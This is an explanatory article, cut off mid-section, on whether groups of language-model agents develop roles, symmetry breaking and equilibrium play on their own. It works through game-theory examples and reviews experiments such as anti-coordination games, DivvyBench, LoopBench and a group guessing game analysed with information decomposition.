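# Do groups of language-model agents develop roles, shared exploration and equilibrium play on their own?

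## What the question means and how it can be tested

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it reads a situation, acts, reads the result and acts again. An action can be a move in a game, a web search, a change to a computer program or a message to another agent. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model and a "harness", ordinary computer code that builds each prompt, carries out the model's choices and feeds the outcome back to it.

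Developers often run several agents on one task. The agents might divide the work, so that one writes and another checks. They might spread out over untried options and pool what they learn, or settle into a pattern that none of them has a reason to leave. They might also all do the same thing, in which case the developer pays several times for one answer. The open question is which of these happens when nobody arranges it. Emergent behaviour here means a pattern in how a group acts that no instruction, code or reward specified. A pattern is not emergent if it comes from a hand-designed heuristic, which is a rule that a person writes to produce it, such as a list of roles, a turn order or a formula for exploring.

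The early role-playing agent frameworks of 2023 and 2024 gave each agent a hand-written role in its prompt, such as "programmer", "tester" or "CEO". Riedl wrote in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025, revised 2026) that it "remains unclear whether agents develop differentiated roles". In August 2026, Liu, Han and colleagues observed in *ExRole* that most multi-agent systems still treat roles as hand-written prompt labels.

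### What the members of a group share

Agents can coordinate only on something they have in common. Their shared context, the information they can all read, ranges from almost nothing to everything the others write.

At the bottom of that range, the agents share only their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that govern its responses. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this case. Copies of one model played a single round with no messages and no memory, and each knew only that the other players ran the same model. A copy could still reason that the choice it found obvious would also seem obvious to the others.

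A shared history of results gives agents a little more information. In Riedl's guessing game, for example, the agents never see one another's guesses, but after each round they all learn whether the group's total was too high or too low. Each agent can adapt, but they all respond to the same feedback.

A message board, a shared file store or a simulated world lets agents leave traces for others to find. An agent that arrives late can see that another has taken a task and pick a different one. But two agents that check at the same moment may both find the task free and take it. When agents read one another's text as it is written, they see it with almost no delay, so one can change its line of reasoning while another's is still in progress.

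More sharing makes it easier for agents to divide work but also to copy one another. Only experiments can settle which effect is stronger.

### A game in which the players must differ

Game theory supplies exact terms for much of this. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff that each receives for every combination of actions. Take two players who each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match:

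| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 picks B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (2013) describes this as the simplest form of an anti-coordination game, in which players do best by choosing different actions.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The game has two that involve no chance: player 1 picks A and player 2 picks B, or the reverse. In either case, a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that when a game has several Nash equilibria, the theory alone does not predict which will occur, and players who choose without communicating may each have a different one in mind.

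The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each player chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both players toss a fair coin, AA, AB, BA and BB each come up a quarter of the time. Two of the four are successes, so the players succeed half the time. Neither can improve on this alone, because A and B do equally well against a player who tosses a coin.

If two players each pick A independently with the same probability *p*, their actions differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one half when *p* is one half. At *p* = 0.9 it falls to 0.18, so two copies of a model that both strongly favour the first option on the list do much worse than two players who each flip a fair coin. If the game rewarded matching instead, the same bias would help, and the players would succeed 82% of the time. A long-run success rate above one half in the original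 game therefore means that the players followed different strategies or that something linked their random choices. Symmetry breaking is the process by which agents in identical positions come to act differently, and the players need it to succeed in this game.

A common signal can link the players' choices. If both players see the same coin toss before they choose, and have agreed that on heads player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B, and on tails the reverse, they succeed every time. Neither wants to deviate, since a player who did would match the other and earn 0. This is a correlated equilibrium, an equilibrium in which players base their actions on a common signal. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Farina (2024), in the lecture notes *Setting and equilibria*, describes the source of the signal as a trusted mediator that can recommend an action to each player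 but cannot enforce it.

In the two-action game, the signal only reproduces the payoffs of the two pure-strategy equilibria, but in other games it can do more. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Forges and Ray (2024) work through one of Aumann's examples, in which a device makes a random draw and tells each player only part of the result. Each player then gets 5, compared with 4⅔ in the best Nash equilibrium.

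The coin alone cannot give the players different roles, because both see the same face. If both followed the rule "A on heads, B on tails", they would match every time. They need a rule that assigns them different actions for each face, so they must already know who is player 1.

Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, showed how identical agents can learn to share radio channels that each carry one transmission at a time. All the agents observe a signal unrelated to radio, such as a clock. For each value of the signal, every agent starts on a random channel. An agent that transmits successfully keeps its channel. Agents that collide each give up their claim with a fixed probability, and an agent without a claim monitors a random channel to see whether it is free. Cigler and Faltings proved that the group reaches an efficient correlated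 equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the group. The equilibrium becomes fairer as the signal takes more values, because different agents win channels at different values.

In a simplified version for the two-action game, each player keeps its action if it earned 1 and tosses a coin again if it earned 0. The pair takes two rounds on average to choose different actions, and has a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row. Independent chance gives the initially identical players different roles, and memory makes those roles last. But Cigler and Faltings designed this rule by hand and wrote it into their agents. The question for language models is whether they arrive at something like it unaided.

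### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Many tasks also involve options whose value nobody knows at the start. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) uses the standard illustration of a gambler choosing between slot machines. Suppose one machine pays a dollar on six pulls in ten and another on four in ten, and the gambler does not know which is which. Pulling the machine that has paid best so far is exploitation, and trying the one the gambler knows less about is exploration. A gambler who settles on a machine after two pulls may spend the night at the worse one, while a gambler who always alternates learns which machine is better but never uses that knowledge.

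Regret is the reward lost through such mistakes, compared with choosing the best option from the start. Over a hundred pulls, the better machine returns about sixty dollars. Alternating between the machines returns about fifty, a regret of ten, and playing only the worse machine returns about forty, a regret of twenty. Good formulas for balancing exploration and exploitation have existed for decades, but an agent that follows one because a programmer built it in is again using a hand-designed heuristic.

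Two gamblers who can see each other's results could each try a different slot machine for a while and then both move to the better one. Economists know, however, that players who pursue their own reward tend to experiment too little, because they ignore what their results are worth to others. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyses players who see one another's choices but not the results. In equilibrium, these players always experiment more than players who also see the results, so adding agents' results to their shared context can reduce exploration.

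Copies of one model face another hazard, even if none of them is selfish. If they read the same evidence in the same way, they will all choose the same machine. Individual agents can also settle on a choice early without any influence from the group. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports that agents choosing between two peers often committed to one within the first few of fifty rounds, frequently to the worse one.

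### Roles and chance differences

Role specialisation means that agents consistently do different jobs, and that these jobs fit together to serve the task. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* defines a close biological equivalent, division of labour, as consistency within individuals combined with variability between them. Both are necessary. Agents have no specialised roles if they all write code all day, because they don't differ from one another, or if they switch jobs at random, because their differences don't last.

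Differences that arise by chance are easily mistaken for roles. If ten agents each choose between two tasks by coin toss for five rounds, each has a one-in-sixteen chance of doing the same task every time. The chance that at least one of the ten will look like a specialist is therefore about 48%. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so copies with identical prompts will differ a little by chance alone.

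*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, a study of simulated worker colonies, corrects for chance with an index:

*D* = *q* / (*p*₁² + *p*₂²) − 1

Here *q* is the average probability that a worker repeats its previous task, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the colony's activity that go to each task. The denominator is the probability of a repeat if workers chose at random in those proportions. When the two tasks take equal shares, random choice gives 0, complete specialisation gives 1 and constant switching gives −1. A colony in which everyone does the same task also scores 0.

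However, *D* can be close to 1 even when no agent differs from any other. If every agent writes code all morning and tests it all afternoon, for example, nearly every choice repeats the agent's previous one. *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* acknowledges that consistency and variability are hard to capture in one number, and reports four.

An agent does not have a role just because its prompt gives it a job title. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) distinguishes roles that only name an identity from roles that attach a capability to the agent, such as access to a particular tool. In its experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, performed almost the same under every professional label, and no better than with no role. The experiment covered only one older model and one set of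 data tasks, but it is a good reason to look for specialisation in what agents do and to disregard the labels in their prompts.

### Three tests

The test of chance checks whether the pattern exceeds what luck or independent agents would produce. In the two-action game, that threshold is one half. Sinishaw and colleagues use a Nash benchmark of this kind because players in a mixed equilibrium randomise independently, so a higher score without communication points to coordination from some other source. However, "beating Nash" here means only beating the worst equilibrium in which the players use the same strategy. In the two-action game, that is the equilibrium where both players choose each action with equal probability, and the two equilibria without randomisation already achieve the maximum score.

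When agents play many rounds, researchers can compare the record of their moves with shuffled versions of it. Riedl shuffles the record in two ways. Swapping the agents' identities removes any pattern tied to particular agents. Shifting each agent's sequence of moves in time preserves that agent's habits but breaks the alignment between its moves and those of the others. If the real record does not stand out from the shuffled ones, there is no such pattern to explain.

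To pass the test of persistence, a pattern has to last. Two agents that happen to pick different tasks once have not divided the work. An equilibrium gives some reason to expect persistence, since no agent gains by being the only one to leave it, but only experiments with repeated play can provide the evidence. A pattern can also persist without being a good one, as with the gambler stuck at the worse machine.

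The test of benefit is whether the pattern helps the task. The usual comparison with a single agent favors the group, because five agents use roughly five times as much computing as one. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the group's performance by the best that a single agent achieves with the same total computing, and counting only a ratio that stays above 1 as a gain from collaboration. Suppose that one agent solves 50 problems out of 100, a group of five solves 60, and the single agent solves 62 when given five times the computing. The ratio is then 0.97, and the extra computing accounts for the group's whole improvement.

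This standard does not fit markets or two-player games, which have no single-agent version. For these, the sensible comparison is with a similar group that lacks the pattern. It also matters whose task the pattern serves, since an arrangement can help the agents while harming the people they deal with.

A group can pass a test of specialisation and fail a test of whether specialisation improves its answers. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) took agents that were solving mathematics problems in assigned roles and deleted the role clauses from their prompts. Across three models, the share of opening cycles in which every agent proposed its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 84.6%. The roles had made the agents specialise but had not improved the first answer. Some of the similarity between agents without roles came from their prompt, which also asked each of them for its current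 best answer.

### How much help comes from outside

Calling a pattern emergent is a claim about where it came from, so tests for it must include a description of what people supplied. People can give the agents more or less help, as the two-action game can illustrate.

| Outside help | What people supply | In the two-action game |
|---|---|---|
| Bare goal | The rules and the payoff | Both prompts state that each player earns 1 if the actions differ |
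| Generic prompt | General advice, the same for every agent | Both prompts add: think about what the other player might do |
| Personas | An invented identity for each agent, without duties | One prompt describes a cautious accountant, the other a restless climber |
| Training on a reward | A score, and many rounds in which the score changes the agents | Both models change according to whether their actions differed |
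| Prescribed roles or rules | The pattern itself | One prompt reads "pick A", the other "pick B" |

The advice in the second row is a theory-of-mind prompt, an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The scale ranks steps by how much of the final pattern a person wrote down. Ranking them by cost would give a different order, since training is far more expensive than adding a sentence to a prompt. Experiments also combine steps. Riedl tested personas alone and then personas with a theory-of-mind prompt, so the results don't show what that prompt would do without the personas.

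A prompt that states only a goal can still help agents coordinate. If one prompt begins "you are player 1" and the other "you are player 2", the agents have a tie-breaker they did not invent. A fixed speaking order has a similar effect, because later agents can respond to earlier ones. The order of the options matters too, so Sinishaw and colleagues rotate the action labels to avoid mistaking a preference for the first option listed for coordination. Personas are a more deliberate form of help. They make the agents different but leave them to decide how to use the difference, since being an accountant or a climber doesn't determine who should take A.

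It is contested whether roles learned through training count as emergent. Training can involve a great deal of intervention, but a role that agents learn from a team reward can still count as emergent, because the reward does not specify which agent takes which role. In the two-action game, the team reward is the same whether player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B or the other way round, so if the trained players settle on one arrangement, their history of play selected it. An assigned role cannot count as emergent, because it is fixed before the first round and finding it in the agents' behaviour shows only that they follow instructions.

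As a practical check, roles count as assigned if someone who had read the prompts, the code and the reward, but had never watched a run, could write down who would do what. By that standard, training can also assign roles, for example by rewarding one agent for writing code and another for finding bugs. What can emerge also depends on the task. The two-action game rewards players for choosing different actions, so they only have to work out who takes which. In a programming task that rewards the team whenever its code runs correctly, nobody has asked the agents to divide the labour, so it is a finding if they do so at all.

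*LangMARL* (2026) describes a borderline case of emergent roles. Two agents begin as identical, generic problem solvers. After repeated rounds of feedback on their joint work, one comes to specialise in structured implementation and the other in critical evaluation, a division that the original prompt did not mention. But the feedback consists of written comments from a central source, which apportions credit between the agents. Unlike a single team score, written comments can describe a job. To the extent that these comments did so, the roles came from the feedback and the case for calling them emergent is weaker.

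## Copies of one model that must choose without communicating

The hardest test of unaided coordination is a single silent round between copies of one model that know they are copies.

### A single round

Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 games of this kind with 13 models. Eleven are open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, are hosted models that the researchers class as frontier. In the two-player games, each copy was given a payoff table with two to ten actions and told to maximise its own reward. It returned a probability for each action, and the researchers used both copies' answers to calculate their expected joint payoff.

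They then scaled that payoff so that the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy (payoff *N*) scores 0, the best joint outcome (*O*) scores 1 and the worst joint outcome (*W*) scores −1. A pair with payoff *a* scores (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if it does at least as well as that equilibrium, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if it does worse.

In the two-action game, *O* = 2, *N* = 1 and *W* = 0. Two copies that each pick A 90% of the time therefore score −0.64 if the game rewards differing and +0.64 if it rewards matching, even though they behave identically in both games.

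Seven types of game counted towards the results:

| Game | What pays | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Choosing the same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | The best come close to the frontier models |
| Stag hunt | Both taking a risky cooperative action | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Public goods | Both contributing, at a private cost | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
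| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperating, though defecting pays each player more | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | Avoiding a clash in which both hold firm | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Matching, though each prefers a different option | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, with Gemma 4 e4B at −0.88 |
| Anti-coordination | Choosing different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | Several below −0.5 |

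Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones, and adding actions made little difference.

In the two-action version of anti-coordination, a score below −0.5 means the copies differed less than a quarter of the time, so each must have favoured one action at least 85% of the time. Gemma 3 12B was among the models that scored this low, though it did well in stag hunt and public goods. In battle of the sexes, identical reasoning can lead the copies to choose different options, because each may pick the one it prefers and their preferences differ.

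A positive score in the prisoner's dilemma means the players departed from equilibrium, because a player always gains by defecting alone. But a copy that expects its twin to make the same decision only has to compare both cooperating with both defecting, and it does better if both cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. "Beating Nash" in these games can therefore mean either finding a good equilibrium or abandoning equilibrium play.

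The researchers also set two teams of two or three copies against each other in six further types of game. With two actions per agent, most models scored below 0 in half of the game types. But all 11 open models scored between 0.06 and 0.59 in a threshold game, which pays only if each team has enough members choosing the required action. With three actions, most models scored below 0 in nearly every type. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that agents find it harder to guess how several teammates will split across the actions when more splits are possible. They left both frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results don't show whether the strongest two-player results would hold in a larger group.

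### Whether the player numbers broke the tie

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures in anti-coordination to the lack of any signal or "player index to break the tie". But they also describe querying the two copies "as Players 1 and 2" and do not print the prompt, so it is unclear whether the copies saw those labels.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Two copies that see exactly the same text draw their answers from the same distribution, and in the plain version of the game no shared distribution beats uniform random choice, which scores 0. The two copies must therefore have seen different text, perhaps a different player number or a table that listed a different player's payoffs first. On this reading, the frontier models were good at using a tie-breaker that the set-up gave them, and several open models failed to use the same one.

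Telling a model that its partner is a copy can also make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light for free, but the players have never agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a net gain of 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt added that the partner was an identical instance. It used the light instead, as if the two copies naturally shared a code, but it switched the light on whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

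### How much randomness identical agents need

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, prove how well identical agents can do when they must make different choices. In their setup, *n* players choose among *n* targets, and the group succeeds only if every player picks a different target. The players are homogeneous, meaning any two given the same input and the same random bits produce the same output. Each player draws *k* random bits and broadcasts them to the rest.

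If all the strings of bits differ, the players can sort them and assign the first target to the smallest string, the second target to the next, and so on. If two players draw the same string, they have the same information and must pick the same target. The best possible chance of success is therefore the chance that no two strings coincide:

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (*n* − 1)/2ᵏ)

The probability that ten players all draw different bit strings is zero with no bits, 2.6% with four bits each, 95.7% with ten and more than 99.99% with twenty. Each player must draw its own bits, and everyone must see them.

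If ten agents that cannot communicate each choose uniformly among ten targets, all ten choices differ with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about once in 2,800 attempts. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that no other shared distribution does better. The limit holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the agents see the same thing, have nothing to tell them apart, and make a single simultaneous choice. Agents that play repeatedly, or can see which targets others have taken, may exceed this limit.

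Patil and colleagues tested the idea on small trained neural networks, not language models. In the two-action game, standard methods with a shared policy succeeded half the time when the networks sampled their actions and never when they took the most probable one. A network that ranked the agents by freshly drawn random numbers succeeded every time, with two players and with three. With unstructured noise in place of the ranking, success fell to one half. A fixed order of play imposed from outside also succeeded every time, so in practice a name or a number can replace the random bits. With five players, training for the random-ranking method did not converge.

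### Dividing eight targets

In DivvyBench, a test by Yuan and colleagues, two copies of a model must clear eight targets in at most ten steps. At each step, both choose a target simultaneously without exchanging messages, but they can see what happened in earlier steps. In one scenario, the targets are coloured balls. A heavy ball needs both agents, while a light ball needs exactly one, and neither agent gets it if both reach for it. A pair that coordinates perfectly clears eight light balls in four steps, while a single agent would need eight.

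Every prompt named one agent Leader and the other Follower, and stated that this label was the only difference between them. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and covered three scenarios with the same rules. The table gives the share of episodes in which the pair cleared everything:

| Method | All light | All heavy | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on coordination | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
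| No advice, one agent's list of targets reversed | 94.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Predict the other agent, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The label alone did not help. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, the pair never cleared the light balls in the coloured-ball scenario, with or without labels. The label "leader" does not specify which balls the leader should take, so both agents reached for the same obvious ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

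A higher temperature adds randomness to the model's output. Yuan and colleagues calculate that agents with one shared distribution can clear eight light balls in the minimum four steps at most 27% of the time. But the test allows ten steps, and two players who picked uniformly at random from the remaining balls would finish in time about 98% of the time. Copies with identical descriptions did so only 11.3% of the time at temperature 1.0, even with the best reasoning prompt in the study. Even at a higher temperature, a model samples from its existing preferences rather than uniformly, and those preferences still pull both copies towards the same ball.

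Predicting the partner fails for a related reason. If an agent expects its twin to take red, it takes blue, but the twin has made the same prediction and also takes blue. With light balls, the agents predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time, even after seeing its earlier moves. With heavy balls, they were right more than 90% of the time but did better without predicting. When only one agent predicted, the result depended on which label that agent had. Pairs cleared the light balls in 97.3% of episodes when it had one label, but in only 74.0% when it had the other, about the same as when both agents predicted.

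In the row with a reversed list, the difference in order was enough to make the two copies choose different targets. Each agent took the first target on its own list, which was ideal for light balls but useless for heavy ones.

The remedy, Theory of Scene, is a block of instructions added to each prompt. It asks the agent to decide whether each target needs one agent or both, and to order the targets as its twin would. If a target needs both agents, both take the first in that order. If targets need one agent each, each agent takes "your share by role over that order". Removing the part about what each target requires cut success on the mixed task from 99.3% to 18.0%. The rule also requires the agents to have different labels. At temperature 0, copies with identical descriptions cleared the light balls in 0.7% of episodes. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and Leader and Follower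 raised it to 100%.

The agents were following a hand-designed heuristic, a person's instruction to divide an ordered list by role, so its success is not emergent coordination. Yuan and colleagues stress that nobody fixed the division of labour in advance, which is true of the individual targets, since the agents work out the order and the shares themselves. Results without any coordination advice also vary between models. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cleared the light balls in 92.7% of these episodes, more than twice the rate of the main Qwen model. The study tested only open models of up to 35 billion parameters, and the main one had extended reasoning switched off.

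### Two colours on an odd ring

Agents that can watch one another over many rounds may notice that they are stuck. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) places 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring, where each picks one of two colours and tries to differ from its two neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, the best possible result is one pair of neighbours with the same colour. If all the agents start with the same colour and each switches to avoid its neighbours, they all switch together and clash again.

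The agents exchanged no messages, but each saw its neighbours' identity numbers and past colours. Each also wrote private notes that went into its own next prompt. The researchers ran 15 steps and repeated each set-up five times. They measured how close the ring stayed to the minimum number of clashes, from 0% for no improvement on the start to 100% for the minimum throughout:

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
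|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Random colours | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Fixed rule: update with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped the loop, while GPT-4.1 Nano and three other OpenAI models stayed in it. But on the two smaller rings, o3 got barely closer to the minimum number of clashes than random colouring did, and the fixed rule beat it on all three rings. Its clearer advantage was that it stopped once it had found a good arrangement. The number of clashes stayed the same or fell in 98.7% to 100% of its steps, compared with 66.7% to 86.7% for random colouring. This measure can mislead, because a ring that flips between two equally bad states also scores well on it.

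In one run on the ring of five, three agents wrote themselves notes to keep their colour while the other two kept switching, and the number of clashes fell to one on the next step. Small random differences between the copies led them to write different notes, which preserved those differences. Cigler and Faltings's radio agents succeed through a similar combination of chance and memory.

The prompt may have supplied much of the waiting strategy that Parsaee and colleagues present as the agents' discovery. Their illustration of the prompt includes a sample answer that suggests waiting a turn and tracking how well each colour has done, but it is unclear whether the agents saw this sample. In a smaller trial, an agent running GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the lowest identity number should switch and the others stay. That idea does not appear in the sample, though it depends on numbers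 that the designers provided.

### The hidden levers

Hayler and colleagues devised a game in which two players each pull one of five levers in each of ten rounds, and they earn a point whenever they pull the same one. Each player sees the levers under a private numbering, shuffled at the start and then fixed, so players who choose the same number may pull different levers. After each round, each player sees the other's choice translated into its own numbering.

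If both players copy the other's last pull, they swap levers forever, so exactly one of them has to move. When asked to write a program for both players, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified this problem and proposed a tie-breaker. Each player starts on its own lever 1. After a mismatch, a player switches to the other's lever if that lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays.

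Suppose Alice's lever 1 is red and Bob's is blue. Blue is number 4 to Alice, and red is number 3 to Bob.

| Round | Alice pulls | Bob pulls | What Alice sees | What Bob sees | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red (her 1) | Blue (his 1) | 4, higher | 3, higher | Both follow |
| 2 | Blue (her 4) | Red (his 3) | 1, lower | 1, lower | Both stay |
| 3 to 10 | Blue | Red | 1, lower | 1, lower | Both stay |

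The two players swap levers once and then stay on different levers until the end. The particular numbers don't matter after a mismatch, because any lever other than a player's own lever 1 has a higher number. The pair scores only if both first pulls land on the same lever, which happens one time in five and earns all ten points, for an average of 2. Six programs written by Opus 4.5 averaged 2.27 when each played against itself.

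The rule works when exactly one player sees the other on a higher-numbered lever. If Alice is on her lever 2 and sees Bob on her lever 4, while Bob is on his lever 5 and sees Alice on his lever 3, then Alice follows, Bob stays, and they match in the next round. Opus 4.5 reasoned as though this always happened, which would be true if both players used the same numbering. With private numberings and random first pulls, exactly one player would see a higher number in half of the mismatched pairs, and the average would rise to 5.6.

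The Opus rule also works with a different partner. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that always copies the other player after a mismatch. When this program is paired with the Opus rule, the two players swap choices in round 2, but then the Opus player stays while the DeepSeek player copies, and they match from round 3. When Hayler and colleagues paired programs that Opus 4.5 had written on separate occasions, the average was 9.18, close to the 9.2 that a pair would average if one player copied and the other stayed from the start.

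Models that chose round by round instead of writing a program did better against their own copies. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08, but a pair that tossed coins after each mismatch to decide whether to follow or stay would average about 8.4.

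## A group guessing game with only collective feedback

Agents that play for many rounds can adjust to results even if they never see one another's moves. In Riedl's guessing game, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, each agent in a group names an integer from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, every agent learns only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents don't know the size of the group or what the others guessed.

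### Why identical guesses fail

Suppose ten agents must make their guesses sum to 53. If they all guess the same integer, the sum is a multiple of ten and cannot be 53. Binary search, the usual way to find a hidden number, always guesses the midpoint of the remaining range. If all ten agents use it, each will guess 25, 12, 6, 3, 4 and then 5, for sums of 250, 120, 60, 30, 40 and 50. Each agent then treats 5 as too low and 6 as too high, with no integer in between, so the group's sum swings between 50 and 60.

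If seven agents guessed 5 and three guessed 6, they would reach 53, but an agent can't tell from the feedback which number to guess. As in the two-action game, identical agents need some way to start behaving differently from one another.

A group can succeed by chance, without complementary roles. If each agent picks 5 or 6 with equal probability in every round, exactly three pick 6 in 11.7% of rounds, and the group has a 71% chance of hitting 53 within ten rounds. In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Riedl found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes choices more random, increased the odds of success by about half. Each extra group member reduced the odds by about 8%.

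### How people solve it

Roberts and Goldstone (2011) introduced the game as Group Binary Search in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*. They tested 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds, half with the directional feedback that Riedl later used and half with the exact size of the error. With directional feedback, groups of two or three needed 6.78 rounds on average, and groups of ten or more needed 11.95.

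In the large groups, each member's adjustments became more consistent over the rounds. Groups whose members differed more in how strongly they reacted finished sooner. Many students in these groups said afterwards that they had stopped adjusting near the target because they assumed someone else would adjust. At least one person in each large group tried to offset an expected overreaction by moving the opposite way, which slowed the group down.

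Roberts and Goldstone also simulated several simple rules for directional games. Under the best rule, each agent started with a random step size, kept it until the feedback changed direction, and then tended to reduce it. Groups of these agents needed 10.29 rounds, which was not significantly different from the students' 10.51.

People may also reason somewhat about one another. *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2024) suggests that roles emerge when each member acts to complement what they expect the others to do. In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone, 2021), which used a different game that ruled out explicit negotiation, most human pairs arrived at an efficient division of labour.

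The students had advantages over Riedl's agents. They sat in the same room, could see how many people were playing, and had ten games in which to improve.

### The three prompts

For the main experiment, Riedl used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents at temperature 1 and ran 200 games in each of three conditions:

| Condition | What each agent's prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Plain | The goal, the agent's own past guesses with the feedback, and an instruction to start with binary search |
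| Persona | The same, plus a paragraph describing an invented person, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music |
| Persona and theory of mind | The same again, plus a secondary instruction to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement the group |

Besides stating the goal, the plain prompt told every agent to use the search that leaves identical agents stuck, so the plain groups had to overcome an instruction that pushed them to act alike. The theory-of-mind prompt advised agents to consider other players and also mentioned roles, such as guessing higher or lower, but it did not say which agent should take which role.

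### Information that only a group carries

Riedl used information theory to look for structure in the agents' guesses. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so a reliable report of the toss carries one bit of information.

If two fair coin flips are each recorded as 0 or 1, their XOR, or exclusive or, is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

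| First coin | Second coin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one of the coins still faces even odds on the result, so each coin alone carries 0 bits about it. Someone who sees both knows the result for certain, so together they carry 1 bit. All of that information is synergy, meaning that the coins carry it only jointly. If both coins were instead copies of the result, each would carry the full bit and seeing the second would add nothing, which is called redundancy.

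Most cases are mixtures. Partial information decomposition splits what two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ reveal about a target *Y* into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundancy + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergy

The information *X*₁ carries alone equals the redundancy plus its unique part, and likewise for *X*₂. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to choose a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the amounts that the two sources each carry alone.

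The amount of synergy depends on the definition. Suppose the result is 1 only when both coins are 1. Each coin alone carries 0.311 bits about the result, and the two together carry 0.811. With the common definition, the redundancy is 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.5. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use a different definition for the same example. They count as synergy only what someone could disclose about the result while revealing nothing about either coin, which gives a synergy of 0.311 bits.

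Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. But measuring synergy doesn't show where a pattern came from. If a programmer wrote the XOR rule into two agents, their synergy would be a full bit even though the programmer had designed the pattern.

### From coins to guesses

Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. With ten agents and a target of 53, the share is 5.3, so a guess of 6 becomes +0.7. These deviations add up to the group's error. The main analysis then reduces every series to two levels, high and low.

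The first measure, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, is the synergy of pairs of agents. For each of the 45 pairs in a group of ten, the sources are the two agents' current levels and the target is the pair's levels in the next round. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

The whole-minus-parts score, Riedl's "practical criterion", asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents do separately:

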